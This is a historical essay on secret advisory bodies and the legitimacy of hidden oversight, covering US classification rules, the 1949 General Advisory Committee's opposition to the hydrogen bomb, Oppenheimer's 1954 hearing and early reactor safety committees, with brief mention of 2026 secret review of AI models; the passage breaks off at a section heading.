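# Secret technical advisory bodies and the legitimacy of hidden oversight

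## What secret oversight is and how to judge it

Secret oversight is the review of a programme by people who keep their evidence, deliberations, findings or rules from the public. Governments have relied on it since the Second World War for nuclear weapons, codes and germ research, often through small groups of outside scientists. Many of these groups were advisory bodies, which could make recommendations but could not decide or forbid anything. In 2026 the United States extended secret oversight to the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

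Secret advisory bodies let reviewers use information that would be dangerous to publish. Checking whether a bomb might go off by accident, for example, requires knowing how the bomb works, and a full published review would reveal that to its readers. But the public then has no way to tell a good review from a bad one. The reviewers may have made a mistake that an outsider would have caught quickly. They may also have been captured, meaning that they serve the interests of the body they oversee. Capture happens in open institutions too, but there a journalist or a rival expert can at least notice it. Secret reviewers often depend on the agency under review for their evidence, appointment and access.

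### Classification, clearances and compartments

Classified information is information that a government has legally restricted to approved people. In the United States, presidents rather than Congress have set almost all the rules, with nuclear weapons as the main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). President Obama's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) set three levels based on the harm that an official could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A limited group of officials makes the original decisions to classify. Anyone who later copies or summarises the material carries the markings over, which counts as a "derivative" decision. Agencies reported 58,501 original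 decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. There has been no government-wide count since then because the agencies' data were too poor to use.

Under Obama's order, a person can see classified material only if an agency head or a delegate finds them eligible, they sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a "need-to-know". A cleared panel is a group of outside experts who have received this permission for a review. The agency under review may well decide who is eligible and what they need to know, which is awkward for an outside review.

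Some classified information is further divided into compartments, which are open only to people with a specific need for it, so even a Top Secret clearance is not enough. The order calls the strictest compartments special access programs. It gives the Information Security Oversight Office, the small office that polices the classification system, a right of entry to these programs, but an agency head can limit entry to the office's director and one colleague, or to the director alone. For exceptionally risky information, the agency head can ask the president to refuse access altogether, and the office has no access until the president answers. By contrast, Principle 6 of the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), a set of proposed international standards also known as the Tshwane Principles, says that oversight bodies should see everything relevant to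 their work, whatever its classification.

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the nuclear rules, traces compartmentalization to the scientists who ran the National Defense Research Committee, rather than to the soldiers who usually get the blame. The committee, a mostly civilian body that President Roosevelt approved in June 1940, wanted to convince officers that academics could keep a secret. This may have worked, but the physicist Leo Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalization had stopped American scientists from realising in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who were not compartmentalized, realised it by the middle of 1941. Szilard loathed the system, and the length of the delay is his own estimate, but the committee's secretary, who had more reason to defend the system, also thought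 it had probably gone too far.

Another story from the same history is disputed. The chemist Harold Urey testified that staff at the Y-12 uranium plant in Oak Ridge learned of the danger of an accidental chain reaction only because a scientist from Los Alamos happened to visit. The plant then adopted a larger safety margin. Decades later a Y-12 veteran replied that the staff had known of the danger all along and that measurements had shown the original equipment to be safe.

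Secrecy also serves purposes other than keeping information from enemies. Kenneth Nichols, deputy to the general who ran the wartime bomb project, recalled advising in 1950 that such a project needed "the degree of secrecy that is essential to avoid interference". The legal scholar Sudha Setty writes in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023), a forum on the history of nuclear secrecy, that officials used the secrecy regime to cover up inefficiency and malfunction as well as to protect the country. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. But only people who can already see the information can spot a breach of this ban.

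### Information that is born secret

Information is ordinarily public until an official makes it secret. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for Restricted Data, which it defined as "all data concerning" the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. Congress added weapon design in 1954. As *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains, anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without any official decision, whether or not that person works for the government. In theory, a private person without a clearance could work out a fact about weapons and have no right to possess it. The rule is milder in practice, because 1998 regulations require the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to decide personally and in writing before privately produced information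 counts as Restricted Data. The first such decision, on June 26, 2001, concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers.

The best-known test of the "born secret" rule came in 1979, when the government went to court to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had drawn on interviews and public sources. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the government conceded the science was already public but argued that the danger lay in setting out certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction against publication. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, newspapers then printed the secret information, the government dropped the case,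 and the article appeared that November.

Zhang and Henderson argue that the same rule could apply to an AI model that assembles public facts into weapon instructions. A company with such a model cannot easily test it for secrets that the company has no permission to know. They write that private conversations with officials might be enough for a few large firms, but smaller ones would need a clear process.

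### Five things that can be secret

A secret body can hide its existence, its members, its evidence, its findings, the rules it applies, or almost any combination of these, so calling it secret does not specify what it hides.

For example, the Public Interest Declassification Board, a US body that deals with official secrecy, met in closed session on November 10, 2026. *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026), published eight days later, names the five members who attended, points to the agenda and lists the topics, including an Air Force briefing on automated classification from an earlier session. The board therefore kept its discussion private while its existence and membership were public.

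At the other end, even the body's name hides what it does. In 1941 the US government's Committee on Uranium became the Section on Uranium, and officials later dropped the word "uranium" and called it S-1, a name that gave no hint of the group's work. Secret membership, a separate matter, can shield reviewers from pressure, but it also stops anyone from pointing out that one of them has a stake in the answer.

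Secret evidence is usually the easiest kind of secrecy to defend, and a body can keep its evidence secret while still publishing its findings. It can release an unclassified summary of a classified review's conclusions, or publish its main text and put the restricted part in a classified annex. Obama's order tells officials to use a classified addendum "whenever practicable" if only a small portion of a document is secret. A body that publishes nothing from a review therefore needs a reason beyond the sensitivity of the evidence.

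Secret rules get less attention than they deserve. *Secret Law* (2018) describes them as a grave threat to democratic accountability and individual liberty, but also as useful for practical security purposes and sometimes harmless. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) gives a good example. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board asked the Patent Office to impose secrecy orders on inventions, and the list of fields used to choose applications for review was classified, so inventors could not look up whether their work was likely to attract the military's attention. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) likewise provides for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess AI models' cyber capabilities.

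### Shallow and deep secrets

Hiding that a body exists differs in kind from other forms of secrecy, because people can ask about something only if they suspect that it exists. The legal scholar David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) builds on a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988 between shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist without knowing what they contain, and deep secrets, whose existence outsiders do not suspect. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but not what the boss said there, the secret is shallow. If she has no idea that any meeting took place, it is deep. She can demand an account of a meeting she knows about, but she has no defence against one she does not suspect.

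Pozen argues that the depth of a government secret is a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. Who knows matters as much as how many know. If a few Justice Department lawyers learn of a plan that only intelligence officers knew about, someone may object that it is illegal. Depth also depends heavily on how broadly the secret is described. Most people assume that defence ministries take confidential advice, but hardly anyone may have heard of a particular panel.

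Efforts to keep a deep secret can also reveal that it exists. American physicists stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941, and a Russian expert who noticed the gap in the journals concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

### Advising, regulating and auditing

An adviser recommends, a regulator can permit or forbid, and an auditor checks conduct against an existing rule. The same people can move abruptly from one role to another. The National Defense Research Committee began with authority to act, but in June 1941 it became part of a larger wartime science office and could then only recommend to that office's head, Vannevar Bush. Some bodies hold two roles at once. The Information Security Oversight Office, for example, writes directives that bind the agencies and also inspects whether the agencies follow them. The roles also fail in different ways. An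 audit can find no violations in a programme that should never have started, because the auditor checks only whether people followed the rules.

A body's title is a poor guide to its power. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board was advisory by name and "requested" more than 41,000 secrecy orders over 40 years. These requests were in effect decisions, because the Patent Office had to impose an order when a defence agency asked for one and could not lift it until the agency agreed. The House Committee on Government Operations wrote that the office "waits table for invention secrecy".

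### Five questions for every case

The bodies governments have set up since 1945 are hard to compare directly because they differ so much in subject and legal form. Five questions make the comparison easier.

1. Who knew the body existed? The answer fixes how deep the secret was, and so whether anyone outside could have asked for an account. Parliament may have known when the public did not.
2. Who chose its members? An agency that picks its own reviewers can pick agreeable ones, without anyone having to tell them what to conclude.
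3. What could it see? A panel that relies on briefings from the programme's own staff will find it hard to discover what the staff have missed or left out.
4. Who had to listen? Advice can be correct and reach nobody. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, chairman of the US uranium committee, failed to pass on an early draft of the British report on whether an atomic bomb was feasible, which probably helped to delay the American work by a significant time.
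5. When could outsiders check it? Under Obama's order secrecy lapses after ten years by default, and officials can set up to 25 at the start. Courts can in principle look sooner, but the House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no judge had ever reviewed whether a patent secrecy order was appropriate.

The *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* place the burden of proof on the authority that wants to withhold information. The authority must give specific reasons, and a minister's certificate that disclosure would do harm is not conclusive. On that view, a secret body's silence should not count in its favour.

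### Effectiveness and legitimacy

The answers help in judging effectiveness and legitimacy, and a body can have either without the other. Effectiveness depends on whether the advice was right and whether it changed anything. A body is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its authority even when they dislike its decisions. Popularity is not enough to make it legitimate, since people can trust a body they know nothing about.

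The physicists' wartime self-censorship is close to a case of effective oversight without legitimacy. In early 1940 they began to hold back sensitive papers, and in June Gregory Breit set up a committee of scientists to review work on nuclear fission before publication. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and ignored graphite for the rest of the war. Nobody can know what they would have done with the right number, but the decision to withhold it looks sound. The physicists had decent reasons to go along, because colleagues ran the scheme and each paper would eventually appear under its original date, so its author kept the credit. People outside physics had no such reasons to accept the committee, since no law or elected official had authorised it and they had no say in it.

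By contrast, the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan US commission on government secrecy, published its report in 1997 and called on Congress to write the standards for classification into law. Anyone could read and dispute its argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute writes that Congress largely ignored the recommendation, and in September 2026 the institute was still calling for the same law.

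Power is a third consideration, and it proves neither of the other two. The patent board got its 41,000 secrecy orders, but it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether they protected anything. The House Committee on Government Operations gave the example of the Navy's anti-fouling ship paint. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that a patent application for the wartime paint would deserve a secrecy order because it would reveal the whole recipe. Years later the Navy developed another paint for the same purpose, patented it without a secrecy order and advertised it for commercial licensing.

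## 1945 to 1954: Secret advice on the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

In May 1945, three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up a secret body called the Interim Committee to advise him on atomic policy. It met eight times, starting on May 9, according to the Nuclear Museum. Stimson chaired it, and almost all its members were civilians. They included James Byrnes, who represented President Truman, as well as Vannevar Bush and his deputy James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised the committee: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. All four advised on how to use the bomb while holding senior posts in the project that was building it.

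### The Franck Report

On June 2 Compton told staff at the project's Chicago laboratory about the committee's findings, which set off a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. A group under the physicist James Franck, which included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race that only international control could stop, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to Japan first.

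The Scientific Panel took the opposite view on June 16. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a two-page Top Secret paper that existed in twelve copies, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. This disclaimer seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper, because whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender is mostly a political and military question.

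Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel had also known next to nothing about the military situation in Japan and had believed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so. But Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* notes that a blockade had cut Japan off from outside resources by that summer. Officials at a White House meeting discussed the Soviet Union's possible entry into the war on June 18, two days after the panel had reported.

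The Franck Report had little effect, partly because it came late. On June 1, the day before Compton spoke to the Chicago staff, the Interim Committee had already settled on using the bomb. Franck's group had no seat on the committee, and because their report was secret they could not appeal to Congress or the public. On June 21 the committee sided with the panel, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. The United States would use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. An open debate might well have ended the same way, but the four physicists who had to judge Franck's proposal lacked the facts about Japan that they needed.

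The panel also advised on the hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the Super. In *In Any Light*, a history of the scientists' part in the hydrogen bomb decision, Galison and Bernstein (1989) found that the panel put research on the weapon first among its proposals in mid-June. By late September the four had turned against it. Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster that the weapon would cause. Los Alamos continued to study it despite their opposition.

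### The General Advisory Committee and the Super

In 1946 Congress put nuclear weapons under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The same law created a General Advisory Committee (GAC) of nine outside experts to advise the agency on its scientific and technical work, which ranged from bombs to reactor safety. The president appointed the members, and they elected Oppenheimer as chairman. The GAC's advice on weapons was classified, but the committee itself was at most a shallow secret because its existence was written into public law.

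The GAC at first supported slow research on the Super. In March 1947 Fermi told his colleagues that the work needed a theorist as able as Edward Teller, the weapon's main advocate, but "with a high degree of pessimism" about whether it was possible. Very little work followed, and Teller later recalled that only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, for eleven months in all.

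*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes the original design as essentially a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb would heat one part of the deuterium until its nuclei fused. The heat from that fusion would set off the deuterium next to it, and so on through the cylinder. Deuterium was cheap, and a longer cylinder would give a bigger explosion, with no obvious upper limit.

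The designers had to solve two problems. The first was ignition, because deuterium fuses only at many hundreds of millions of degrees, which is hotter than an atomic bomb could make it. They hoped to ignite it by adding some tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that fuses with deuterium at a lower temperature. But tritium had to come from the reactors that made plutonium, and producing each kilogram meant giving up about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. The second problem was propagation, because the reaction would die out if the burning deuterium lost heat faster than it produced it.

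The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez wanted the United States to respond with an all-out effort to build the Super. Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, agreed. So did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the AEC. The AEC asked the GAC whether the country would use such a weapon if it had one, and whether a Super would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs.

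The AEC had asked the GAC questions that went beyond narrow technical matters. Critics tended to forget this when they later complained that the physicists had strayed into strategy and morals.

### The report of October 30, 1949

Eight of the nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30, while Seaborg was in Europe. They had much better access than the Scientific Panel had in 1945. They heard from the diplomat George Kennan on Soviet intentions, from AEC intelligence staff and from General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber briefed them on the science. The officers apparently had not agreed on what the Super was for. Bradley thought its main value was "psychological", according to the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman. Alvarez, who was not invited, stood at the entrance to the building and watched the participants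 come and go.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began by recommending more nuclear weapons. Its members wanted more uranium and plutonium, battlefield atomic bombs, and continued work on the "booster", an atomic bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to explode more efficiently. They were not pacifists, and they did not oppose all research on fusion.

None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the Super. They objected on technical grounds that only a full-scale test could show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. Still, they thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They could not say whether it would be cheaper than atomic bombs per unit of area destroyed. They also warned that it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations"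 much further than the atomic bomb had.

The advisers also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement of policy. The statement would describe the weapon's scale and main fuel but omit the ignition mechanism and the role of tritium. This request is a good example of advisers separating design secrets from the facts the public needs to judge a policy.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon, and attached two annexes. Conant wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith, Lee DuBridge and Oliver Buckley also signed. They wanted an unconditional commitment never to build a Super, which they said "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the United States could retaliate just as well with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also saw a chance to set limits on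 total war "by example".

Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They condemned the Super in even harsher moral terms, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more cautious. The United States would invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought that even without inspections, other countries would probably detect a test by anyone who cheated. If the Soviet Union refused or broke the pledge, the United States could reconsider.

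The members wrote all this in a weekend, and the haste left gaps in their reasoning. Galison and Bernstein point out that neither group answered the other. If atomic bombs were an adequate reply to a Soviet Super, it is unclear why American restraint should depend on a Soviet promise. The members also did not explain why, after supporting slow research for over two years, they now wanted a renunciation. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Several participants later said that Conant had led the opposition.

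DuBridge gave a fuller strategic argument in December. The area that a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area:

1,000^(2/3) = 100

No real target was that large, and he thought that 30 atomic bombs could do the same job. Each Super would use the nuclear material of four atomic bombs, plus tritium that took up enough reactor time to make four more, so building one would mean giving up about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for further costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed. McMahon had already drawn the opposite lesson from similar figures. He told Truman that if 143 atomic bombs could destroy the same 1,000 square miles as one Super, there was no moral line between them.

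### How Truman decided

For a while the advice seemed likely to prevail. On November 9 the AEC's commissioners split three to two against the Super. But its supporters lobbied hard. The GAC's members had gone home after their meeting, which Rabi later regretted. On November 23 the Joint Chiefs wrote that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had the weapon and the United States did not.

Almost nobody outside the government knew about the debate. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts how Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, revealed the secret on November 1, on a television programme about whether there was too much secrecy in the atomic programme. Johnson argued that there was not, because scientists could not be trusted with less. As an example, he said that they were trying to build a "superbomb" with a thousand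 times the effect of the Nagasaki bomb, and that they longed to tell everyone this top secret. Hardly anyone noticed until the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on November 18.

Truman was furious and barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the Super in public. People now knew the secret existed and could ask about it, but those who knew most could not answer. The rule restricted the weapon's opponents more than its supporters. Arthur Compton and the chemist Harold Urey, who were no longer advising the government, publicly backed the weapon, while the GAC's members could not publish their reasons for opposing it.

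Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who met as a group only twice. Acheson had consulted Oppenheimer and could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On January 31, 1950, the three recommended going ahead, although Lilienthal was reluctant, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting.

Truman announced that day that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a Top Secret version of the order, he added that nobody was to release further official information without his approval. Lilienthal wrote that when he told the GAC, it was "like a funeral party".

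Truman told Lilienthal that the government could have re-examined the question quietly if Senator Johnson had kept silent, but that public excitement now left him no choice. Wellerstein takes this fairly seriously and thinks the leak probably forced a decision. Galison and Bernstein consider Truman's choice "virtually inevitable" given his own views, his trust in Acheson and the pressure from Congress. The leak may therefore have affected the timing of the decision more than its outcome.

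Several opponents of the hydrogen bomb believed they had lost the argument because of secrecy. Polling only partly supports this. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent supported Truman's decision and 18 per cent did not. Yet about half preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed. Voters did not know that two government advisers had suggested this. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever raised the possibility of an alternative with the other.

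### Fuchs and the wrong secret

The day after the announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had been spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, had worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. He had given the Soviets the design of the atomic bomb, which probably saved their programme a year or two. He had also attended a secret conference on the Super in April 1946, so officials feared that the Soviet Union had the American plans for the Super too. On March 10 Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing the hydrogen bomb, before anyone knew whether it would work.

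Most of what Fuchs knew about the Super was wrong. Within months of Truman's announcement, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that ignition would take far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then found that the reaction would probably die out unless deuterium nuclei fused two or three times as readily as measurements suggested. New measurements made the outlook worse. In a Top Secret history of 1952, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained in part through a freedom of information request, Bethe concluded that the work of 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong. He wrote that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". Bethe may have underrated Fuchs a little, since *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), a history from a Russian nuclear weapons centre, acknowledges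 that espionage helped early Soviet work, although Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently.

Bethe later said that Ulam and his colleagues could have done their calculations earlier, since the data already existed. The physicist Richard Garwin, who designed one of the key experiments, suspected that some people, "maybe Teller", had been happier with optimistic figures than with measurements. Secrecy probably made this worse. Few physicists worked on the Super, and need-to-know rules sometimes stopped them from discussing technical problems even with colleagues. The GAC had noticed that the theory was weak, but it had no staff of its own to redo the calculations, and its five-year forecast was too hopeful about the design it was reviewing.

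The forecast came true anyway because of a new idea. In early 1951 Ulam proposed using the explosion of an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Teller suggested doing this with the bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave. The old design had relied on extreme heat, but fuel squeezed to a very high density lost energy more slowly as it burned, so the reaction could sustain itself without large amounts of tritium. On November 1, 1952, the United States tested the Teller-Ulam design in an explosion called Mike, which released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT.

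Oppenheimer supported the new approach and later called it "technically sweet". Some of the GAC's objections no longer held, particularly those about cost and feasibility. The moral objection was at least as strong as before, because the weapon could now be built.

### Was the advice right?

The government declassified almost all of the GAC's report in 1974, so outsiders could finally check it 25 years after the decision. The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined it the next year in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He first addressed an old accusation that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had exaggerated the technical difficulties to support a moral objection. York pointed to their estimate of a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years and wrote that, given what people knew in 1949, the estimate "could hardly have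 been more positive".

York then asked what would have happened if the United States had followed the advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel and yielded a few hundred kilotons. York argued that this would not have upset the balance, because the United States would already have tested a 500-kiloton ordinary atomic bomb, as it did in November 1952. But the Soviet test would have prompted a large American programme. In what he called the "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, and the United States would have followed, or even led, between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because it takes years after a first test to build many weapons.

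York thought it more likely that Soviet scientists would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have had the Mike test to copy. Mike proved that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have contained clues to it. Hirsch and Mathews give some support for this. Bethe told them that the fallout could have revealed the compression to a competent team, and that British scientists had learned the idea from Soviet debris. He could not prove that Soviet scientists had done the same.

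Scientific American, which published York's article, summed up his verdict on the GAC's opposition as "basically correct".

The usual reply is that Soviet work would have gone ahead anyway, and it had certainly begun before Truman's decision. The physicist Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, joined a Soviet study of the hydrogen bomb in June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) describes how the Soviet government made the weapon a high priority after its atomic test of August 1949. Fandom's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes Sakharov's view that American academics had been unfair to Teller for wanting the bomb.

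This reply seriously weakens the majority annex, whose signatories hoped that American restraint would set an example. It weakens York's argument much less, because he had already assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore the example. A better objection is that York took the American invention for granted. Bethe described the Teller-Ulam idea as the product of "a series of accidents", one of which was the design chosen for a 1951 test that the AEC had added in response to the first Soviet bomb. Without the crash programme, that test might not have happened, and the idea could have come years later. The Soviet Union might then have had the only hydrogen bombs for longer than York allowed. York would answer that the American stock of atomic bombs was still enough to deter an attack. That is plausible, but the Joint Chiefs also worried about how allies and voters would react, which his answer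 barely addresses.

The GAC was therefore probably right that the United States could safely refuse a crash programme in 1950, and right to doubt the design. Its hope that refusal would do some good is much harder to defend. York himself thought the chance of preventing or greatly delaying the hydrogen bomb was much less than even, though worth a small risk. The government expanded the production of atomic bombs broadly as the GAC had recommended, and rejected only its advice on the Super.

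### The hearing of 1954

Supporters of the Super had begun to treat the advice as a sign of bad faith years before the hearing. In February 1951 Strauss told Gordon Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the programme. William Borden, McMahon's chief aide, wanted the AEC to fill its vacancies with people who favoured the weapon. In November 1953 Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The next month the AEC, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, who had recommended secrecy in 1950 to avoid interference, sent the letter of charges.

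Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's past links with communists, which the government had known about for years. But Nichols also listed his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and claimed he had kept opposing it after Truman's decision. The AEC's three-member hearing board also considered his wish to delay the Mike test. Bush had urged the same delay. He told the board that the test had ended the chance of a simple agreement to hold no more tests, which would have been "self-policing" because any violation would have been visible at once. Bush also objected that the charges could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions.

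The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The two members in the majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among their reasons. On June 29, 1954, the AEC's commissioners upheld the result four to one. The majority based their opinion on his character and associations, and said they were not punishing him for his views on the weapon. Henry Smyth, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb as a commissioner in 1949, dissented.

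Oppenheimer's advice was not the AEC's formal reason for withdrawing his clearance, but other advisers had little reason to find this comforting. The government had asked the GAC for a frank opinion, kept it secret, and then allowed prosecutors and hostile witnesses to use it against Oppenheimer, its chairman. He could not publish the report in his defence, though it would have shown that five colleagues had signed the same annex, that two more had called the hydrogen bomb evil, and that all eight had thought it could probably be built. The AEC did publish the hearing's transcript, and Galison and Bernstein argue that historians' heavy reliance on it produced a misleading picture of two fixed camps. Most of the scientists had changed their minds at least once.

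The harm the hearing did to candour is hard to measure, because nobody can count the advice that scientists withheld. Some officials clearly saw value in making scientists careful. When the Fuchs case broke in 1950, Strauss told the FBI's director that it would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly". The hearing gave scientists reason to be careful in private too, because it showed them that a classified opinion given in good faith could be used years later as evidence about their loyalty. When Oppenheimer's secretary read the report in 1949, she correctly predicted that it would get him into a lot of trouble. In 1957 he suggested to an interviewer that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

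## 1947 to 1974: Safety advice inside the Atomic Energy Commission

Besides the GAC's advice on weapons, the AEC needed advice on the danger of accidents at its own reactors. At first it controlled every reactor in the country. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build them too, and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the agency that later took over nuclear safety, describes the tension between these tasks. In early 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby told his colleagues that their "great hazard" was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

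Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered creating two agencies in 1954. They decided against it because there were too few reactor experts to staff both, and a conflict of interest seemed a minor drawback. The AEC then gave licensing to its Division of Civilian Application, which also promoted civilian reactors. Harold Price, the lawyer who ran the division, had no laboratory of his own, so he had to get safety data from the AEC's reactor developers, the companies that wanted licences and a committee of outside experts.

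### The Reactor Safeguard Committee

That committee began in June 1947 as the Reactor Safeguard Committee. Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's main advocate, chaired it for six years and was strict about reactors. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but Teller thought that a reactor accident could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked each designer to describe the worst possible accident and the equipment that would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible accident that the designer had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. Teller recalled that friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". The committee's first engineer thought that safeguards should rest on experience and resigned after one meeting, although he gave the pressure of other work as his reason.

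The committee worked in private and could only advise. The AEC valued its frankness, but the commissioners considered weighing safety against the rest of the programme their own decision and did not consult the committee on it. Such a panel could easily have become a formality. Teller's group probably stayed strict because the burden of proof was on designers, and because the government owned the reactors, so no private investor lost money when the group asked for changes.

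By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for how much controlled land a reactor needed around it. If P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts (the heat it produces, about three times its electrical output), the radius R of this exclusion area in miles is:

R = 0.01 × √P

A 10-megawatt reactor produces 10,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the radius is one mile. A 3,000-megawatt reactor, the size of a large power station today, produces 3,000,000 kilowatts:

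R = 0.01 × √3,000,000 ≈ 0.01 × 1,732 ≈ 17 miles

Mazuzan and Walker give the same distance for a reactor with 1,000 megawatts of electrical output. A circle of that radius covers about 940 square miles, roughly three times the area of New York City.

The committee assumed that the reactor had no building around it and that half of its fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, would escape in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and for time to evacuate, but a person at the edge of the exclusion area could still receive a potentially fatal whole-body dose of 300 roentgens. In setting the rule, the committee was very cautious about the size of the accident but less so about protecting people just outside the fence.

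Utilities wanted plants near their customers because long transmission lines cost money. Engineers proposed getting around the rule by enclosing reactors in airtight steel or concrete buildings. In 1962 the AEC published new siting criteria based on doses. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later replaced the AEC as regulator, these allowed 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid over two hours at the edge of the exclusion area. For this kind of radiation a rem is roughly a roentgen, so the whole-body limit was about a twelfth of the dose in the old rule. But the exclusion area could be much smaller, because designers could now count on the building to hold back most of the radioactive material. Safety came to depend less on distance, which anyone could measure on a map, and more on expert judgments about containment.

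In July 1953 the AEC merged Teller's group with a second committee on reactor sites to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Its members could discuss reactor safety publicly in general terms. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences. The committee's opinions on particular reactors stayed inside the AEC.

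### The letter on Fermi 1

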